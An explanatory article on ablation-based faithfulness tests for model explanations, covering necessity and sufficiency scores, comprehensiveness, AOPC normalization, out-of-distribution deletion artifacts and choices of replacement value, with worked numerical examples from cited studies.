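# Measuring Which Parts of an Explanation Are Load-Bearing for the Behavior Explained

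## What does it mean for a behavior to depend on part of an explanation?

An explanation of a machine-learning model's behavior is an account of why the model produced a particular output. Most explanations have several parts, such as words, sentences or separate claims, and some may have nothing to do with the output. A part is load-bearing if removing or changing it alters a measured outcome, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer. Researchers look for load-bearing parts by testing the parts one at a time.

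### Kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of explanation is a set of highlighted words from the model's input, called a rationale. If a model labels a film review positive, the highlighted words might be "a joy from start to finish". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets where people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Two of the seven source collections also contain free-text rationales, which are justifications in ordinary sentences. A model that answers "forest" to a question about where to find leaves might add, "A forest is full of trees, and trees have leaves."

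A language model can also write out its steps before it answers. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", and then answer "Austin". The model processes these steps when it produces the answer, so changing a step can change the answer. Deleting a sentence from a justification written afterward cannot change the answer, because the answer already exists.

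The newest kind of explanation describes the inside of the model. As a language model processes text, it produces a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. In one case they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a hungry rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The same description also quoted a line about a white jacket, which does not appear in the prompt. Anthropic's plain-language account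 of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses the jacket as an example of how descriptions can be wrong. Since one description can contain both a part that looks important and a part that looks invented, it makes sense to test the parts separately.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation means removing or neutralizing a piece of something, called the unit, to see what changes. The unit is necessary for an outcome if removing only that unit makes the outcome disappear. It is sufficient if keeping only that unit preserves the outcome.

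Suppose someone leaves home with two keys. If both fit the only lock on the front door, either key is sufficient to get back in and neither is necessary. If the door has two locks and each key opens one of them, both keys are necessary and neither is sufficient.

A model may respond to either of two factors alone, or only to both together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a credit model that penalizes an applicant if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. In another of the paper's examples, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, so correcting either one removes the whole increase.

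Statements about what a behavior depends on describe the model, not the world. A credit model may depend on a factor that has no effect on whether people repay. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the inputs as causes and the output of a fixed, trained model as the effect.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turned the two ideas into scores. They gave eight language models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 fields such as age and financial goals. Each model had to choose one of 13 financial advisors for the client and name the three fields that had influenced the choice most. To score the necessity of a field *f*, the researchers changed only that field and asked again three times:

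*PN*(*f*) = answers that differ from the original ÷ valid answers

To score its sufficiency, they kept the field, replaced the other 17 with "unknown", and again asked three times:

*PS*(*f*) = answers that match the original ÷ valid answers

The list of advisors was never removed, so sufficiency was measured only relative to that list. Among the fields a model had named, the ranking by necessity agreed only weakly with the ranking by sufficiency, so a field that changes a decision when altered is often not the one that can preserve the decision alone. The correlation was between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model, where 1 would mean the same order. In a second task, rating how risky a prompt was, the range was 0.38 to 0.87.

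The same definitions apply to circuits, which are connected groups of components inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if it reproduces the behavior while everything outside it carries activations from a different, corrupted input. Strict necessity and strict sufficiency are hard to achieve because many behaviors run through several redundant pathways.

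### Faithfulness and plausibility

People tend to accept explanations that make sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce similar text, but nothing in that training makes the text reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

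People's ratings of an explanation can't establish whether it matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Improvements in people's decisions can't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model relied on.

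A model's own account of its reasons raises the same problem. In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues compared the weakest of the three fields a model named with the strongest field it left out. The omitted field scored higher on necessity in 57.6% of comparisons and on sufficiency in 58.1%. Some of this is probably chance, because the test compares the highest of up to 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score comes from only three trials. The evidence is clearer in the risk-rating task, where the models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence by both measures.

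Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will fail on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. Ablation suits that approach because it gives a number without relying on human opinions of the explanation. But the number measures dependence, and more than one thing can depend on the explanation.

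### Three relations

"Load-bearing" can mean that a prediction depends on words in the input. In the couplet about the carrot, one could test this by deleting "carrot" from the first line and checking whether the second still ends in "rabbit". A prediction can also depend on the steps of the model's written reasoning, because the model processes those steps as input before it answers.

A reader can depend on a claim in the explanation. The reader may be a person predicting the model's answer from the explanation, or it may be the reconstructor, the half of an NLA that rebuilds the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. This test does not involve the model being described, whose activation is already recorded, so deleting a claim affects only the reconstruction.

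Finally, the model's behavior can depend on the internal state that a claim describes. To test this, researchers change the state while the model runs and watch the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the couplet's description so that the rabbit became a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

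A result for one of these relations does not carry over to the others. In the question about Dallas, the answer presumably depends on the word "Dallas". That alone leaves open whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas or has simply memorized "Austin" as the reply. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount how Lindsey and colleagues settled the matter for Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They suppressed an internal feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on a state that no word in the question names, and deleting words from the question could not have isolated it. (The features came from a second model trained to imitate the first, but the changed answer came from the original.)

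The gap between what a reader needs and what the model uses is wider. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The remark about vocabulary may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the remark about bad news would not affect the reconstruction, even if the remark is true. Replacing it with a false remark about the activation's purpose would not affect the reconstruction either, provided that the wording still led the reconstructor to the same activation.

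*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports mismatches in both directions. Dingeto trained language models to keep chosen content readable in their activations. A simple decoder could then recover the content, but altering the activation barely changed the model's behavior. In a publicly released NLA, the reconstruction hardly responded to most of the specific details in the descriptions, even though the model's own next-word predictions did reflect such details.

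### What a test must fix in advance

A rationale could mean that the prediction needs these words or that these words are enough, and it doesn't specify which. Shanklin and colleagues prove that a test of necessity and a test of sufficiency can rank the same two rationales in opposite orders, even when neither test contains an error. They trace such conflicts to choices built into each test. Before anyone can say that a part is load-bearing, they need to settle the unit, the way of removing it, the outcome and the baseline for comparison.

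An explanation can pass a test as a whole but come close to failing when its claims are tested one at a time. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions fitted an activation. The right description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

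How a unit is removed matters because something usually has to take its place. In the risk-rating task, Pawar and colleagues replaced the passage containing a risk with a passage from a contrasting category. The average necessity score for the risk that a model had named first was 0.706, but it was still 0.311 when they replaced the passage with another expression of the same risk. Part of the apparent dependence on a risk is therefore sensitivity to wording. Removal can also leave text unlike the model's training data. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that only changes the model has learned to handle count as evidence.

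Some outcome measures detect smaller changes than others. If deleting a phrase lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, the phrase is load-bearing for the probability but not for the label, which stays the same. Pawar and colleagues count any change of answer, so they treat a one-point change in a risk rating the same as a change from 1 to 5.

The baseline is what the result is compared with. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and an applicant falls short only in comparison with someone else. Official guidance gives two example baselines, the average among applicants at or just above the passing score and the average among all applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo illustrated their procedure with a favorable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the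 passing score, because the notice is meant to explain why this person was refused rather than approved. An applicant with middling savings may fall well short of the 75th percentile but still match people who barely got the loan.

Tests on words need a baseline for a different reason. Deleting any words can disturb a model. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the words in film reviews that a scoring method called LIME had ranked highest, and the probability of the predicted label fell by an average of 0.187 across several amounts of deletion. Deleting words ranked at random lowered it by 0.058, nearly a third as much.

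## How do deletion tests score the words of a rationale?

DeYoung and colleagues score a rationale by running the model on two shortened versions of the input. One version lacks the rationale and keeps everything else. The other keeps the rationale and nothing else. For each version they record *p*, the probability of the label that the model predicted from the full input:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full input) − *p*(input without the rationale)

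sufficiency = *p*(full input) − *p*(rationale alone)

Suppose a model labels a film review positive with a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 when someone deletes the words highlighted as the rationale, and to 0.80 when only those words remain. The comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the model loses most of its confidence without the rationale. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the rationale is nearly enough by itself. Both scores are drops in probability, so a high sufficiency score, confusingly, means that the rationale is insufficient.

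Either score can be negative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a review sentence whose rationale is "the greatest family-oriented". Those words alone made the label "positive" more probable than the whole sentence did, presumably because other words in the sentence lowered its probability.

A rationale can also score well by being long. If it covers the whole text, its sufficiency score is zero, and deleting it leaves nothing to support the prediction. The scores therefore mean little unless the reader knows the rationale's length.

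### Ranked words and single words

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score, so someone has to decide how many of the top-ranked words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first set this cut-off at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that this rule can't be used where human rationales are missing, and that scores can't be compared across datasets with different cut-offs.

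The alternative is to use several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the ranked words and average the drops. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = [sum of the drops at every cut-off] ÷ [number of cut-offs + 1]

The extra 1 stands for the untouched input, where the drop is zero. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.38 and 0.50, the sum is 1.20 and the AOPC is 1.20 ÷ 6 = 0.20. A word at the top of the ranking is missing from all five shortened texts, while one in 30th place out of 100 is missing only from the last. The average is therefore higher for methods that rank the important words first. AOPC works the same way for sufficiency, with the top words kept instead of deleted.

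DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews to compare two rankings of the same model's input words. One came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's answers on altered inputs. The other came from attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much it draws on each word. The attention ranking agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness score (0.187 against 0.129), which means the model relied more on the words LIME ranked highest.

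Leave-one-out scoring deletes a single unit, puts it back, and goes on to the next. For language models the unit is often a whole document in the prompt, and the outcome is the probability of the response that the model gave. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so *AttriBoT* (2024) uses logarithms:

score of source *i* = log *p*(response | all sources) − log *p*(response | all sources except *i*)

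Scoring 100 sources takes 101 runs of the model, one with all the sources and one with each source removed. Because the method removes only one source at a time, it can miss sources that duplicate each other.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from the prompt of a model trained to forecast events. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect, the forecast changed but the model's written reasoning did not, so a reader would not have learned from the reasoning that the forecast depended on that article.

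*SelfCite* (2025) applies both deletion tests to the sentences that a language model cites in support of a statement, and uses the result as a training reward. The first part of the reward is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences disappear. The second is the change when only those sentences remain, with a rise counted as positive. When the two are added, the term for the full context cancels:

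reward = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | everything else)

The reward thus compares the citations directly with the rest of the context.

### Why raw scores do not compare across models

A second, less confident model might read the same film review and give "positive" a probability of 0.60 from the full text, 0.325 without the rationale and 0.55 from the rationale alone. Its comprehensiveness score is 0.275, half that of the first model, which suggests that it depends less on the rationale. Its sufficiency score is 0.05, also half, which suggests that the rationale alone comes closer to reproducing its prediction. But both differences could come from its lower confidence in the full text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, note that a comprehensiveness score can never exceed the model's confidence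 in the full input, so the second model could not score above 0.60 with any rationale.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, correct for this by running the model on an empty input. The difference between *p*(full input) and *p*(empty input) is the amount of confidence that the text as a whole contributes. They call it the null difference and express both scores relative to it:

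normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency ÷ null difference

They also count negative drops as zero and keep the results between 0 and 1, so that higher is better for both. If both models in the example give "positive" a probability of 0.30 on an empty input, the apparent differences vanish:

| | Confident model | Less confident model |
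|---|---|---|
| *p*, full input | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| *p*, rationale deleted | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| *p*, rationale alone | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Null difference | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The correction fails when the null difference is small. If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the full text and 0.50 to an empty one, the null difference is 0.10, so a drop of only 0.08 becomes a normalized score of 0.80. Carton and colleagues saw this with a simple logistic regression classifier that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Its probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7, and its normalized scores were very high. The model's output on an empty input may also be a poor baseline, because an empty input is unusual.

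Dividing by the null difference also doesn't correct for how widely a model spreads its reliance across inputs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both models output 1 when all four inputs are present. Removing the inputs one by one, from largest weight to smallest, produces total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first model, an average of 0.75. In the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both rankings are perfect explanations, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on a single input. The null difference is 1 for both models, so dividing by it changes neither score.

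Edin and colleagues instead search for the word orderings that give the highest and lowest possible AOPC for each model and input, and place the observed score between those limits. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Trying every ordering is feasible only for very short texts, because even 12 words have 479 million orderings. An approximate search took about ten minutes for one text of 512 tokens, and news articles needed a much wider search than reviews.

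The correction often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within one model. Raw scores can therefore still be used to compare two explanations of the same model on the same data. They are less reliable for comparing different models, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without normalizing the scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper, reports the corrected version alongside the two original scores.

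### How human rationales score

Researchers often judge a machine-made rationale by its overlap with words that people marked. This overlap can stand in for a measure of faithfulness only if the human rationales themselves pass the deletion tests. Carton and colleagues checked whether they do on six datasets, which covered personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, film review sentiment (two datasets), reading comprehension, fact checking, and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the most accurate of the four.

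The human rationales' average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa, and often far lower with simpler models. But in five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees), so the same human rationale can score worse on sufficiency with a better model.

The paper's examples show several ways this can happen. In one, a model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotators didn't mark the album's title as evidence, and the words they did mark preserved almost none of the model's confidence on their own. In another, a comment contained two insults and the rationale covered only one, so deleting the rationale lowered the probability of "attack" by just 0.001.

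Sometimes the annotators were right, but the model had not learned the rule they used. In one example, they marked "sits" and "laying down" as the contradiction, since a man who sits on a couch is not laying down on it. Deleting those words removed nearly all of the model's confidence in its answer, but keeping only those words restored almost none of it.

The model's default prediction also affects the score. For harmless Wikipedia comments, the human rationale is usually empty because there is no attack to mark. RoBERTa tended to predict "no attack" even for an empty input, so these empty rationales looked almost perfectly sufficient. After normalization, they appeared barely more informative than no text.

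A model can also lose confidence without losing accuracy. When Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the human rationales in a reading-comprehension task, its confidence fell by about 0.15 on average, but it answered more questions correctly. On one set of film reviews, its confidence fell by almost the same amount and its accuracy fell too.

Kamp and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test with four small language models and six datasets. They argue that the score reflects the words around the rationale more than the rationale's own strength, and rename it "contextual impact". Their evidence is that the models were generally more accurate on texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the rationale alone fell furthest short, than on texts with the lowest. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because the score measures a drop in the probability of the correct label, and a probability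 that is already low on the full text can't drop much further. Their broader point still holds, since the score compares a rationale with its context and can change when only the context does.

Researchers can also ask larger models to mark the important words. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They compared the marked words with human rationales, with words ranked by methods that trace the model's computation, and with random words. The words the models marked were faithful rationales, whereas the tracing methods tended to pick formatting and structural tokens. They tested faithfulness only for correct predictions, so the result does not cover explanations of mistakes.

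### Random words as the comparison

Deleting more text usually lowers a model's confidence more, regardless of which words are deleted. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports deletion results for a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe and quotes passages to justify each label. Deleting all the quoted passages lowered the probability of "unsafe" by 0.439 to 0.808, depending on the training and test data. Drops of that size are strong evidence that the label depends on the quoted text. The paper also reports that the drop grew with each additional passage deleted, but this is weaker evidence, because deleting randomly chosen passages would probably have a similar, if smaller, effect.

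A fair comparison deletes random text with the same total length and number of separate pieces as the rationale. The length must match because longer deletions remove more evidence of every kind. The number of pieces must match because deleting fifteen scattered words can damage fifteen sentences, while deleting fifteen consecutive words may remove one clause and leave the rest readable.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show that a score can mislead without comparing it with the score for random words. They trained models on one collection of reviews and tested five explanation methods on others, expecting the explanations to get worse on unfamiliar data. Many scores rose instead, even though they were normalized. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of a method called DeepLift rose from 0.16 on Yelp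 to 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. Random words rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead over random words stayed at 0.04, so its explanations had not improved. Its scores rose because deleting words, even random ones, affected the model's predictions more on the film reviews. In another pairing of training and test data, random words scored 0.27, higher than DeepLift (0.25) and attention weights (0.22).

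*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used matched random passages to test explanations of clinical-trial forecasts. Three forecasters used a trial's registered plan to estimate the probability that the trial would stop early. Two were language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, which also quoted up to five pieces of evidence. The third was a probe, a small statistical model that adds up the weights of named concepts found in another language model's activations. For each of its five most influential concepts, the probe cited the passage where that concept was most active.

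For each of 250 plans, Shen deleted the cited passages and measured how far the forecast moved in either direction. Shen compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random passages, with a total length within 25% of that of the cited ones.

| Forecaster | Change, cited passages deleted | Change, random passages deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 |
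| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 |

The probe's explanations score well ahead of deepseek-v4-flash's on the ratio of the two columns, and subtracting the second column from the first gives the same order. The explanations from deepseek-v4-flash rank as the most faithful on the first column alone, but its forecasts also moved a good deal when random passages were deleted.

The probe's advantage did not extend to a second task, estimating how many participants a trial would enroll, where the ratios for all three forecasters were between 1.8 and 1.9. Quotations from the same language model can therefore be good evidence of what its answer depends on in one task but little better than random passages in another.

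The random sets were on average 11% to 20% shorter than the cited ones, which probably inflates every ratio a little. Shen counted movement in either direction, so any inconsistency in a language model's answers between runs would add to both columns and pull its ratio toward 1. The language models also gave coarse answers. All of deepseek-v4-flash's probabilities were multiples of 5%, and for 37% of the plans its forecast did not change after the evidence it cited was deleted. When deletion did change a forecast, the direction matched the cited evidence in 79% of cases for the probe and about 74% for the two language models, a much smaller gap than the ratios suggest.

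Shen drew one random set per plan, which is enough for an average over 250 plans but not for judging a single explanation, since one draw may happen to include an important passage. *XU-RS* (2026) draws 20 random tokens for every question. It measures a model's uncertainty by the width of the range of probabilities the model assigns to its answer. The test blanks out the top-ranked token, records the change in width, and subtracts the average change from blanking out each random token in turn. A positive result means that the top-ranked token is more load-bearing for the model's uncertainty about that question than an average token, though it may still have little effect on which answer the model gives.

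## Why can deleting words give a misleading score?

A deletion test treats a fall in probability as a sign that the model needed the missing words. But a text with words cut out of it is also unlike the texts in the model's training data, which makes it an out-of-distribution input. The probability may fall because the content is gone, or because the text now looks strange. The score combines the two:

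observed drop = effect of the missing content + effect of the strange form

Suppose a model labels a film review positive with a probability of 0.90, and deleting a phrase lowers this to 0.60. If the broken sentence alone lowers the probability by 0.20, the missing content accounts for only 0.10 of the drop, and the score makes the phrase look three times as important as it is. If the broken sentence instead raises the probability by 0.20, the missing content lowered it by 0.50, and the score understates the phrase's importance. Real effects may not simply add up, and a deletion test can't measure them separately.

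Comparing a rationale with random words controls only for the damage that all deletions have in common. Deleting a verb can make a sentence ungrammatical when deleting an adjective would not, so a rationale full of verbs might score higher than random words simply because deleting them breaks the grammar.

In images, covering a region can make it seem more important than it is. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that covering regions outside a tumor pushes a classifier toward "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. A test that covers one region at a time would wrongly count those regions as evidence of disease. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) finds that blacking out pixels skews predictions toward unrelated classes, and that the resulting LIME explanations are indistinguishable from random ones.

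### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In their reading-comprehension task, they shortened only the question, not the accompanying paragraph. One paragraph described how Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. They cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model gave the same answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency score of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which makes it look better than the whole question.

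The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full ones. Feng and colleagues also showed people the shortened questions next to versions of the same length that had been shortened at random. People preferred the non-random versions only 53.7% of the time.

Another paragraph named the practice sites of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos had practiced. Without the word "Broncos", no reader could tell which team the question was about. The model still answered correctly with about the same confidence, so a deletion test would score the team's name as unimportant. Feng and colleagues consider that score correct and think the model fails to use the name. But the model might use the name when it is present and guess when it is missing, in which case the deletion test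 has missed a load-bearing word. If changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" changed the answer to the Panthers' practice site, that would show that the answer depends on the name.

Feng and colleagues attribute models' confidence on nonsense inputs to training that never teaches them to be unsure about unanswerable ones. They trained the models further, rewarding uncertainty on the remnants. Performance on normal questions barely changed (from 77.4 to 78.0), but the average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One remnant changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?". People's score on the remnants rose to 51.6. Which words appear sufficient can therefore depend on how a model handles fragments, even when its performance on whole questions barely changes.

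### What people expect a score to reflect

The usual objection to deletion is that nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar text caused the resulting drop. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) traces this objection to Hooker and colleagues, whose ROAR method retrains models on reduced inputs, and considers the objection too weak. For a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Asking what the model would have done if the shortened text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

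Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a score to reflect how the model learned to interpret words as evidence. But the model has learned nothing about the unfamiliar text that deletion can produce, so its response depends heavily on its designers' settings and on the random seed, which determines its starting weights. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

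They illustrate this with a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Each test replaces the word with the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, and compares the model's outputs for the two. The training data contained no lone mask tokens, so the model's output for one is largely arbitrary, yet every importance score depends on it.

To make shortened texts familiar to the model, they add a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. If the remaining words contain no evidence for the label, the best the model can learn is how common each label is, which is a reasonable baseline. This training lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points.

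It also changed the explanations' scores. The table shows sufficiency scores, in percentage points, for a task where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Lower scores are better.

| How the words were chosen | Ordinary training | Training on shortened texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Best of many random sets | −1.5 | 15.4 |

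Anchors looks for words that keep the prediction the same while other words vary. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Anchors scored better than LIME on the ordinary models and worse on the retrained ones. The last row comes from trying about 1,000 random sets of words for each text and keeping the best set. On the ordinary models, this search usually found a fragment that made the prediction at least as confident as the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to find when fragments are unfamiliar to the model, because more of those fragments push its confidence to an extreme.

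Unfamiliar text may not cause all of the change. The retrained models may rely on different words, and raw scores are hard to compare across models. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that their training may not entirely remove the influence of the random seed.

### Ways to remove a unit

Researchers who remove a word make different choices about what, if anything, to put in its place. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the padding token, a symbol that normally fills short texts to a fixed length. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text alone and stops the rest of the model from using the word, because deleting it would shift the positions of later words and require splitting the text into tokens again.

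Each choice measures something slightly different. The last two rows of the table apply only to vectors, such as activations or the numbers that represent an input word, because words can't be averaged.

| Replacement | Question | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What does the model do with the shorter text? | Broken grammar, shifted positions |
| Blocked attention | What if other words could not draw on this one? | Gaps that may be absent from training |
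| Mask token | What if the word were hidden? | Unfamiliar to models that never trained on masks |
| Neutral filler | What if this symbol stood here instead? | The filler can have an effect of its own |
| Text from a language model | What if something else plausible stood here? | It may repeat the lost content or add new evidence |
| Value from another example | What if this unit came from an unrelated input? | It may conflict with the rest of the input |
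| Mean | What if this unit had its average value? | The average may match no real input |
| Constant with the lowest expected loss | How well could the model do without this unit's information about the input? | It can preserve information that all inputs share |

Hase and colleagues compared five of these methods on RoBERTa and a similar language model, BERT. They removed the same random words each time and treated lower accuracy as a sign of stranger input. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method, and replacing a word's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse. Replacing words with text from a language model was often more than 10 points worse, although the result should look the most natural. But lower accuracy doesn't always mean the input is stranger. If most of a review is missing, fluent new words can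 turn it into a different review with a different correct label.

BERT and RoBERTa also learned from masked text before they were trained as classifiers, but most current language models learn by predicting the next word and may never see a mask. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested such a model, an instruction-following version of Gemma-2b, in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. Depending on how they picked the words to replace, 93% to 99% of sentences with mask tokens were out-of-distribution, compared with 63% to 81% with blocked attention and 20% to 81% with deletions. When a second language model filled the gaps with words meant to change the label, the figure was 1% to 11%.

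A version of Gemma-2b trained to classify these sentences flagged almost none of the altered ones, whatever the removal method. This is only weak evidence that the alterations were harmless, because such training can make a model less sensitive to odd text.

Natural replacements create a different problem. Given "The acting is superb and the film is a ___", a language model will probably add more praise, so the review stays positive and the deleted word looks unimportant even if the classifier relied on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute over natural replacements in work on numerical data. Janzing and colleagues would almost always set a feature to a chosen value regardless of the other features, because letting the others determine it confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that this tests models on combinations that never occur, which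 can make closely related features look far too important.

Words can also be partly removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) builds on a method that randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero, removing more from words with low importance scores. This avoids a sharp cut-off between kept and deleted words, but a partly erased vector can still be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

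### The least harmful constant

Researchers who study a model's internals face the same choice when they replace a component's value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage this can do. The replacement can delete information about the input, or it can "spoof" the model by inserting false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals.

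To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they look for the constant that does the least harm. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's normal output for an input *x*, and *M*(*x*, *a*) its output when the component has the fixed value *a*. The optimal constant is

*a*\* = the *a* that minimizes the average of loss(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*)) over all inputs *x* in the task

where the loss measures how far the altered output is from the normal one. No replacement chosen without reference to the input can have a lower expected loss. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average over the constants it might turn out to be, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any loss above that of *a*\* must therefore come from spoofing.

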